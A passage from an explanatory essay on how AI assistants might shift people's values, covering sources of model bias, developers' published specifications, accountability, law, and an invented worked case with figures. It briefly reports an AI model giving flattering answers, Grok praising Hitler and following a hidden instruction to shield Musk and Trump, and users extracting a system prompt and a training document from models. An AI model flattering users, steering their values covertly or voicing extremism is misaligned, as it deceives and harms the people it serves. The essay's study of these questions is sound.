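where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the odds are 1.22 to 1, so the man hears the first reply 55% of the time, just as the raters would have wished. With β = 0.1, they are about 7.4 to 1, and he hears it 88% of the time. A developer who weakened the penalty to make the assistant more useful could therefore end up with a one-sided assistant, although the raters had almost no preference.

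The rater can also be another model working from a written document. Anthropic has Claude write training conversations and rank possible replies using a constitution, a long description of the values the company wants Claude to have (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). A sentence an employee writes in that document can influence millions of conversations.

The last influence on a model's values is the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A company can change it in minutes without retraining the model. Businesses that build products on another company's model write their own system prompts, so the model's developer may not have chosen the values a product favors.

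Researchers with access to the company's systems can often tell these sources apart by putting the same questions to the finished assistant, the assistant without its system prompt, and a version saved before the rating stage. A lean that appears only in the finished assistant comes from the system prompt. If the saved version already has the lean, the most likely source is the text the model learned from.

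### Chosen openly, chosen in secret, or chosen by nobody

When a company has chosen a lean and published it, the judge has a document to read and knows who wrote it. Publishing Claude's constitution, for example, lets critics of Anthropic ask about the particular people behind it. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, does this with the ethicists who shape Claude's values. But Anthropic trained Claude on such a document before publishing it. *Claude’s new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own values, and that an Anthropic employee confirmed the company had used it in training. The official version came out in January 2026. Until the text leaked, people using that model could read Anthropic's earlier statements of its aims, but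 not the document that had shaped the model.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a plainer case of secrecy. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. That may be true, but users learned of the instruction only because they got Grok to reveal it.

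Outsiders can hide a bias too. Anthropic reports in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which the company bans. The people running these campaigns chose the values, and the developer is responsible for how well it looked for those people.

The best recent evidence of a lean in chatbots' advice that apparently nobody chose comes from a journal article by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the article, which tested whether chatbots advise people to keep whatever already exists. In one pair of questions, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The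 chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

Wynes and his co-authors wrote 24 such scenarios and ran each one at every cost from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This made 4,800 questions for each of six chatbots. The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. The researchers put the odds of a go-ahead at 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The averages alone give a smaller ratio,

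(0.70 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (0.34 ÷ 0.66) ≈ 4.5,

probably because the researchers' estimate compares each dilemma with its own counterpart. On either figure the lean is large. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, and two newer models showed the same pattern.

People have this bias too, which suggests that the models learned it from human text. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, a 2023 paper, had already found considerable status quo bias in language models. But imitation can't fully explain every such habit. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred inaction over action more strongly than people did. The models also changed their moral advice depending on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no", which people did not.

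We don't know whether the status quo lean extends to family life. Wynes and his co-authors tested policy dilemmas, and found no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. If it does, an assistant would push users towards loyalty in a country where daughters usually nurse their parents and towards freedom in one where they don't. After a population had moved from loyalty to freedom, the same assistant would start defending the new arrangement and make it harder to move back, though no one would have decided any of this.

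Now that the Waterloo results are out, though, developers can no longer plead ignorance of the lean in policy advice.

### What developers publish about influence

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, which includes "being wary of actively promoting its own views". The company's reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward those views "could have an outsized effect on society". It therefore also wants Claude to avoid making people's opinions more alike. Claude may still say what it thinks or call a claim false. Anthropic tells Claude to suspect manipulation if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out.

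This test catches deliberate steering, but it would miss the status quo lean, because a model wouldn't be uncomfortable about a lean it isn't aware of.

OpenAI's position has changed. Its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). By 2025 the company wanted models to answer sensitive questions without promoting an agenda, and had added that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda" (quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*). The October 2026 version lists five core values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

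In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to a shift in values, where OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". The model may raise something the user has overlooked, such as the regret that might follow an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, finds the document broadly similar to the old one and still a set of rules, whereas he sees Anthropic as emphasizing character.

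OpenAI also promises in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. It says it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, since this would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is reasonable, but a company that trains a model on rated answers settles some moral questions even if it doesn't want to.

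xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions and the company had blamed an unauthorised change. In July, the published prompt told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Grok then posted praise of Hitler. xAI removed the line and blamed a change to code outside the model, which had led Grok to echo extremist posts. That line governs what Grok asserts, and unlike the other two companies' documents it has nothing to do with protecting the reader's judgement. Publishing prompts also exposes only one layer. Users noticed that same month that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, although its prompt did not tell it to.

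All these documents state intentions, and the models can depart from them. Anthropic admits in the current edition of *Claude's Constitution*, on its website, that Claude may not always live up to the document, and promises to report the differences. It also says some specialised models don't fully fit the document. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the October Spec. A judge should therefore use the documents to learn what a company was aiming at and measure the model's lean separately. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) offers one method, putting questions from established surveys to 31 models and comparing their answers with those of people in Germany.

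### What being answerable involves

Accountability for an AI's lean toward certain values requires disclosure, a way for people to contest the lean, someone with the power to correct it, and someone who faces consequences if it does harm.

Disclosure has to cover measured results as well as aims. It also has to show whether the developer, the company that built the product or the user is at fault. OpenAI writes the Spec, other companies build products within its limits, and users give instructions within the limits those companies set. Anthropic likewise lets businesses switch off Claude's balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example in an app for practising debates. If the man's assistant came from a relocation firm that had switched off this balance, his complaint is mostly against the firm.

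A lean in a model's answers is harder to contest than a wrong answer because no single user can see it. Somebody has to be able to collect the evidence, put it to the company and get a reasoned reply by a fixed date. A Lawfare commentary on Claude's constitution says it is unclear what the document means for the average user. It could give users a standard to hold the company to, if the company agreed to answer complaints that cite it.

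Companies can correct a model, as OpenAI did when it began withdrawing its flattering update within days. It is less clear who can make them do so, or stop them from correcting in the wrong direction. Soon after Anthropic published Claude's constitution, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* pointed out that the company had not said who was in charge of changes or who had to approve them. The article also argued that it was far too early to make the document hard to amend. That is right, but a company can keep it easy to amend and still say who decides, give reasons and keep the old versions available. Correcting the model does not help people whose values it has already shifted. They would need to be told that the model leaned to one side, and perhaps be given the best case for the other.

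At present, the consequences fall mainly on users and the people around them, such as parents whose children moved away. A company might pay for independent tests, for notifying users, and for research into whether they want help reconsidering. Compensation for a changed value would be very hard to calculate, and offering it would assume that the new value was a loss.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a short version of this standard. To assess whether someone is gaining power legitimately, Claude is meant to consider whether the process is fair, whether elections, courts, a free press or other oversight can check the power, and whether the person acts openly. Anyone judging a shift in values can ask the same questions about Anthropic and its competitors. These companies gained their audience mostly by making products people wanted, which is a fair process, and they have become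 more open about their aims. They are weakest on oversight, because almost nobody outside a company can examine which way its model leans on questions of loyalty and freedom.

### Neutrality, openness, public choice and user choice

Many people think developers should simply aim for neutrality, and part of that aim is achievable and testable. Professionals who deal with the public manage something like it, and Anthropic uses that comparison when it asks Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. An assistant that recommends keeping a bird-migration pause should also recommend introducing it at the same cost, unless the cost of changing course explains the difference. It should judge a quarrel the same way whichever spouse describes it. Developers can measure and reduce such failures without taking sides.

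But consistency doesn't settle which considerations the man should hear first, or how many should be about his parents rather than himself. An assistant that always gives equal numbers of each treats the two values as equally important, which people on both sides may reject. Saying nothing leaves him with whatever he already thought. AlgorithmWatch makes a related point about officials in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, since a chatbot that summarises a policy area for them also selects what they see.

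Openness about a model's values, which some people conclude must replace neutrality, helps auditors, journalists and rival companies but protects individual users only weakly. Claude's constitution is 84 pages long, few people will read it before using Claude, and warnings did not reduce the effect of the slanted writing aid. A company also can't disclose a lean it hasn't discovered. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that values written as plain text leave a great deal to the model's interpretation, so political slogans can capture a system and vague principles fail in new situations. Readers therefore can't tell from the published text how the model will apply it.

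The public could choose the values instead. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The researchers trained a model on each constitution, and the one trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on language and mathematics. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with its Spec. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

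Both trials show that developers can do this without ruining their products. In both, though, the company decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers, so the public only advised. If a public vote were binding and 70% of people put freedom first, the assistant would push the other 30% toward that view in every conversation, and as their numbers shrank, the next vote would be more lopsided. Voters the assistant had already influenced would also be judging by altered values. And a thousand people from many countries cannot represent every country.

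The public is better placed to decide how an assistant may influence people than which values it should favour. Citizens who disagree about loyalty can agree that companies should measure whether an assistant favours one side, and that it should present the other side when asked. Such rules would need regular revision. Edelman and colleagues warn that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while the technology moves quickly.

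Others would leave this to the market, which does offer real protection against leans that companies publish. Anyone who dislikes Claude's values can use ChatGPT, Grok or a model they run themselves. But the market does little about a lean that the products share. Only 6.2% of the variation in the Waterloo study came from the choice of chatbot, and three competitors moved people in the same direction in the dilemma study by Rahman and colleagues. Users also have to notice a lean before they can switch away from it, and those who choose by values may pick the assistant that agrees with them.

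So a judge shouldn't accept any one of these as a complete answer. A developer with a good defence would have tested for inconsistency, published the leanings it couldn't remove, followed rules on influence that it did not write alone, and left users with a competitor that really differs.

### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a law against manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic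 situation.

A company can break the rule without intending harm, because the rule covers effects as well as aims. The Act's introductory recitals include harm that builds up over time. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 acknowledge that a system might learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it. They also allow lawful persuasion, which works openly and respects people's autonomy.

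Article 5 therefore doesn't exclude a shift for being slow or unintended, but its other conditions mostly do. A lean toward the status quo is hardly a manipulative or deceptive technique, and a tendency to mention one side's considerations more often might not be one either. Proving that a particular man would have stayed at home is close to impossible. Coming to value freedom over loyalty is not a significant harm unless a court takes a side between the two. The article better fits companion apps that pressure lonely users to stay, especially if those users lose money or their health suffers.

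In the United States, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, the specification or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

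Unlike most voluntary commitments, the order holds vendors financially responsible. A vendor that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem in time must cover the cost of removing the model. But the order shows how hard it is for a government to define neutrality, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out. People who regard those as ordinary fairness will see the rule itself as biased.

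It does little about a slow, unintended shift, because it covers only what agencies buy, not what the public uses at home, and forbids only judgements that developers encode intentionally. Companies may well sell agencies much the same model they offer everyone else, so a test written for a contract could still reveal a bias that affects the public. Neither law requires developers to find out whether their assistants are changing people's values, which is the duty most needed to deal with a shift of this kind.

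### Whether accountability can settle legitimacy

A company can meet every condition by publishing which values its assistant favors, answering complaints, correcting mistakes and paying for independent tests. Its assistant may still have shifted people's values unfairly, by exploiting their loneliness or hiding half the relevant considerations. These measures don't make such a shift fair, but they do make it much more likely that someone will notice and stop it.

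The harder case is when the method is fair but nobody is answerable. An assistant gave the man true and balanced reasons, he weighed them, and he would reach the same conclusion after hearing his aunt's best case. The company behind the assistant publishes nothing and allows no outside checks. It would be odd to tell him that his view of family is illegitimate because of how the company is run, since that doesn't make his reasons any worse.

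His society still has a complaint. The company could change the lean next month without anyone outside knowing, so the fairness of this shift depended on its goodwill or on luck. That is a wrong under the power test, even if the shift itself was fair. In the same way, people may use a good bridge built by an unelected mayor while they demand an election. The remedy should be to require the company to accept outside testing and answer for its choices, without trying to change people's values back.

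Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the method was fair, especially if the company has since withdrawn the version people talked to.

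## Combine the results into a verdict: a worked case

In this invented case, a judge must combine the results of the main tests into a verdict. A country surveys the same 10,000 adults before and after AI assistants become common. The share who agree that grown children should care for ageing parents at home falls from 62% to 54%. Researchers trace 5 of the 8 points to AI assistants and the other 3 to things like housing costs. The judge assumes that the assistants moved nobody the other way, so the 5 points represent 500 people. If the assistants had turned 700 people against home care and 200 towards it, the net change would be the same, but the judge would have 900 people to account for.

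The survey question measures an attitude to one duty, so the judge can call the change a shift in values only if answers to other questions about family loyalty moved too. In this case they did. A fall like this isn't alarming in itself. *Attitudes Towards Filial Responsibility in 11 European Countries* (Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka, 2024) found that agreement with a similar statement weakened in ten of the eleven countries between 2001 and 2017, before AI assistants were in common use.

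| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant with its reasons removed | 2 of the 5 points remain | 300 people changed only because they heard reasons, and 200 would have changed without any |
| Human advisers with the same content and pace | 3 points | Human advisers would have moved about 300 people |
| The assistant's verdict reversed | 30% of users follow it | Many users take the assistant's word, so a new lean could move them again |
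| Approval after disclosure | 400 of the 500 approve, as do 390 of 500 people steered towards home care | Almost nothing about whether the method was fair |
| The company's conduct | No published document mentions the lean, and the company corrects it once researchers report it | The company was not open, but it did respond |

### Which results overlap

Two of the five points remain without reasons, and the AI also moved people two points further than the human advisers did. Each result puts 200 people in doubt, but the results don't show how many people are in both groups. The total in doubt could therefore be anywhere from 200, if the groups are identical, to 400, if they don't overlap. That leaves between 100 and 300 people who are not in doubt on either ground.

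One more experiment, in which the human advisers state their conclusion without reasons, would help explain the AI's lead. If they move nobody, reasons add 3 points for both the humans (3 − 0) and the AI (5 − 2), and the AI's whole lead comes from people accepting its bare stance. If they move people by 2 points, reasons add only 1 point when a human gives them but 3 when the AI does, so the lead comes from the AI's reasons moving people more.

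The deference result also overlaps with the others. Thirty per cent of 500 is 150, but most of those 150 would already be among the 200, because someone who adopts a bare verdict is likely to change even when the reasons are missing. The 30% describes users in general, and the 500 who changed may defer more than most.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide up the causes of a disease. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, one exposure accounts for 16.7% of cases and another for 37.5%, but together they account for about 44%, not 54%, even though nobody had both exposures. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the separate shares sometimes add up to more than 100%. That would happen here if the judge added the 2 points that remain without reasons, the AI's 2-point lead and 1.5 points for deference, because the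 total of 5.5 exceeds the whole shift.

Approval changes none of these numbers. Of the people who moved away from home care, 80% are glad, but so are 78% of the people whom researchers steered towards it by the same methods. With 500 people in each group, a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. Even if every fairly persuaded person approved, a single approval would raise the probability that the change was fair only from 50% to

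1 ÷ (1 + 0.78) ≈ 56%.

### A divided verdict

Three of the 8 points have nothing to do with AI and need no verdict. About 300 people (3 points) changed their views because of reasons they heard, and the judge has no ground for calling that disempowerment. About 200 more (2 points) would have changed theirs without hearing any reasons. Exposure isn't always unfair, but these users had no way of knowing that the assistant leaned against home care. The judge should therefore find that the assistant shifted their views illegitimately, even if nobody intended it to.

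The judge separately finds that the company fell short, because it either knew about the lean and kept quiet or never looked for it. The company deserves credit for the correction, which came too late for the 200.

None of the tests checked whether the reasons were accurate and balanced, so the judge can say that reasons moved 300 people but not that the reasons were good. If 120 of them went back to their old view after hearing the strongest points the assistant had left out, only 180 would remain in that group. The judge should also report the split as a range. If the experiment shows that between 1 and 3 points remain without reasons, that means 100 to 300 people, not exactly 200. The experiment can estimate how many people shifted without reasons but can't identify them, so any notice about the lean has to go to everyone who used the assistant.

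### Change one result at a time

Before seeing any results, the judge decided to call the shift argument-driven if less than 1 of the 5 points remained without reasons, exposure-driven if more than 4 remained, and divided otherwise. Each row below changes only one result.

| Changed result | What happens to the verdict |
|---|---|
| Without reasons, 0.5 points remain | The shift counts as argument-driven. The finding about the company stands. |
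| Without reasons, 4.5 points remain | The shift counts as exposure-driven, and the company has far more to answer for. |
| Human advisers produce 5 points | The verdict stays divided, but the AI has no special power over people. The remaining worry is its scale. |
| Human advisers produce no change | The 300 come into doubt, because the same reasons persuade nobody when a human gives them. |
| 60% of the 500 follow a reversed verdict | That is 300 people, so at least 100 of those who seemed to need reasons will drop their view without one. |
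| Only 100 of the 500 approve | The split is the same, but the case for helping people reconsider becomes much stronger. |
| The company knew about the lean and hid it | The split is the same, but the company is now guilty of concealment. |

People usually approve of whatever values they end up with, so a rise in the number who approve from 400 to 450 would hardly matter, but a fall to 100 would be striking.

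The row in which human advisers produce no change is the hardest to interpret. People may have learned from experience that the assistant is more accurate than human advisers, which would make it sensible to trust its reasons more. Or they may treat a reason from an AI mainly as a sign of authority. The judge would have to move the 300 from "argued for" to "unresolved" until someone checked the assistant's accuracy.

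### Common errors

Combining the results into one score is a tempting mistake. Suppose the judge gives the case these marks out of ten: 6 for reasons, 6 for the human comparison, 7 for deference, 8 for approval and 3 for accountability. The average is 6. The company then publishes a thorough account of how its assistant leans, which raises the accountability mark to 8 and the average to 7, although the way people were persuaded hasn't changed. The approval mark also raises the average, though approval is nearly worthless as evidence. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by rating false beliefs, value judgements and actions separately. One measure also can't substitute for another. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

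Another mistake is to judge the method by whether one likes the new value. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, asked 462 Americans about ways of influencing the public without force or payment, such as telling people what most others do. Some read an example in which the technique encouraged high earners to claim tax breaks, and others read one in which it encouraged poor families to claim help with food. Although everyone was asked to put the example aside and judge the technique in general, liberals found it more acceptable after a liberal example, and conservatives after a conservative one. Opinions of another technique, automatic enrolment, followed the same pattern among 107 senior state and local officials, so experience in government did not prevent the bias. When the researchers left the examples out, political leanings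 made no reliable difference. This is a further reason to hide the assistant's direction from whoever assesses its method in the home-care case, at least until they have written down their findings.

Missing evidence is easy to mistake for evidence of no effect. If nobody had run the experiment without reasons, the number of people who changed without them could be anything from 0 to 500. A judge who wrote "no evidence of exposure-driven change" would be treating an unknown number as zero. A completed test can mislead in the same way if it is too small. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between the three chatbots in their dilemma study, but the largest gap they reported was 0.145 points on the values scale, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.372 or more. A developer who reports finding no effect should have to say how large an effect the test could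 have missed.

Averages can hide groups that fared very differently. Suppose 100 of the 500 were isolated people who used the assistant for hours a day, and 90 of them changed without reasons, compared with 110 of the other 400. The overall share would still be 40%, but it would be 90% among the isolated users and about 28% among the rest. A judge who looked only at the average would overlook how badly the assistant had served the isolated users. In the survey by Kääriäinen and colleagues, a single figure for all eleven countries would have shown a decline and hidden Britain, where agreement rose. They suggest that cuts to publicly funded care may have forced families to do more.

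But a difference between groups may be noise. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested AI-written scenarios that make distant policy risks feel personal. Estimated effects were larger in every comparison for people less familiar with the subject or the technology, but the planned statistical tests confirmed the difference only in comparisons with a placebo. Experiments that remove a possible cause have the same problem. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) estimated how much of the effect of a candidate's race disappeared when voters had another piece of information. The estimate was 5.5 percentage points among Democrats and −2.4 among Republicans, but only the first was statistically significant. The judge should name the groups in advance, and make sure each is large enough to test, before treating one as a special case.

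### The cost of each wrong verdict

A judge can wrongly call honest persuasion disempowerment, or wrongly clear a shift that somebody steered. The first error can do harm because it gives somebody a reason to intervene, and governments that want to control what people value already make this kind of argument. A 2022 Russian presidential order lists "a strong family" and "continuity of generations" among the country's traditional values and names the media, the United States and foreign organisations as threats to them. Since 1 March 2026, the culture ministry has been able to refuse release to films that "discredit or deny" those values, according to *Will films be banned in Russia from 1 March?* (2026), an article from the human rights organisation Memorial. A lawyer there expects that even films about unhappy marriages could be at risk.

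Russia has since extended the idea to AI. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, describe a law that took effect on 1 September. Developers of large models can get state support, and possibly protected markets, if their models pass an assessment against the same traditional values. The detailed rules were not in force when the paper was written, but under one proposal accredited laboratories would test models' answers. In such a country, a finding that chatbots had disempowered people by weakening their sense of duty to their parents would be very useful to the censor. It would also insult the 300 people in the invented case who heard an argument and agreed with it.

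The opposite mistake, judging a steered shift legitimate, is harder to notice and may be harder to undo. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn from what people write, influence what they think, and then learn from what they write next. It found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after new versions of GPT came out. That fits the loop, but a change in who was using the chatbot, or for what, could produce a similar drop. If the loop is real, the 200 people's new view would enter the next model's training data, and the model would present it to later users as common opinion. Families might also stop asking for services that help people care for parents at home. If those services then closed, people who changed their minds would find it hard to go back.

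Neither mistake is always worse, so the judge can't adopt a permanent rule such as "when in doubt, clear the AI". Philosophers of science discuss a similar problem under the name of inductive risk. Their argument, as *Inductive Risk* puts it, is that the practical costs of being wrong should influence how much evidence people demand before accepting a claim. Here that means setting a different standard of proof for each remedy. If F is the cost of acting against honest persuasion and M is the cost of leaving a steered change alone, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the change was steered exceeds

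F ÷ (F + M).

The judge might put M at 4. Making the company publish its assistant's lean and notify users does little harm if the persuasion was honest, so F is perhaps 1, and the judge should order both steps if the probability of unfair steering is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Suspending the assistant until it passes outside tests would take a useful tool away from millions of people, so F is perhaps 9, and the threshold is 9 ÷ 13, or about 69%. A judge who thinks there is a 50% chance that the lean steered the 200 unfairly should therefore order publication and notification but leave the assistant running.

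The verdict can change even if the evidence doesn't, because F and M can change. If home-care services were about to close for good, M might rise to 16, and the threshold for suspending the assistant would fall to 9 ÷ 25, or 36%, so the same 50% would be enough. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the case, and people who disagree about loyalty and freedom will also disagree about F and M. But a judge who has to write them down can't quietly demand more proof when they like the new value.
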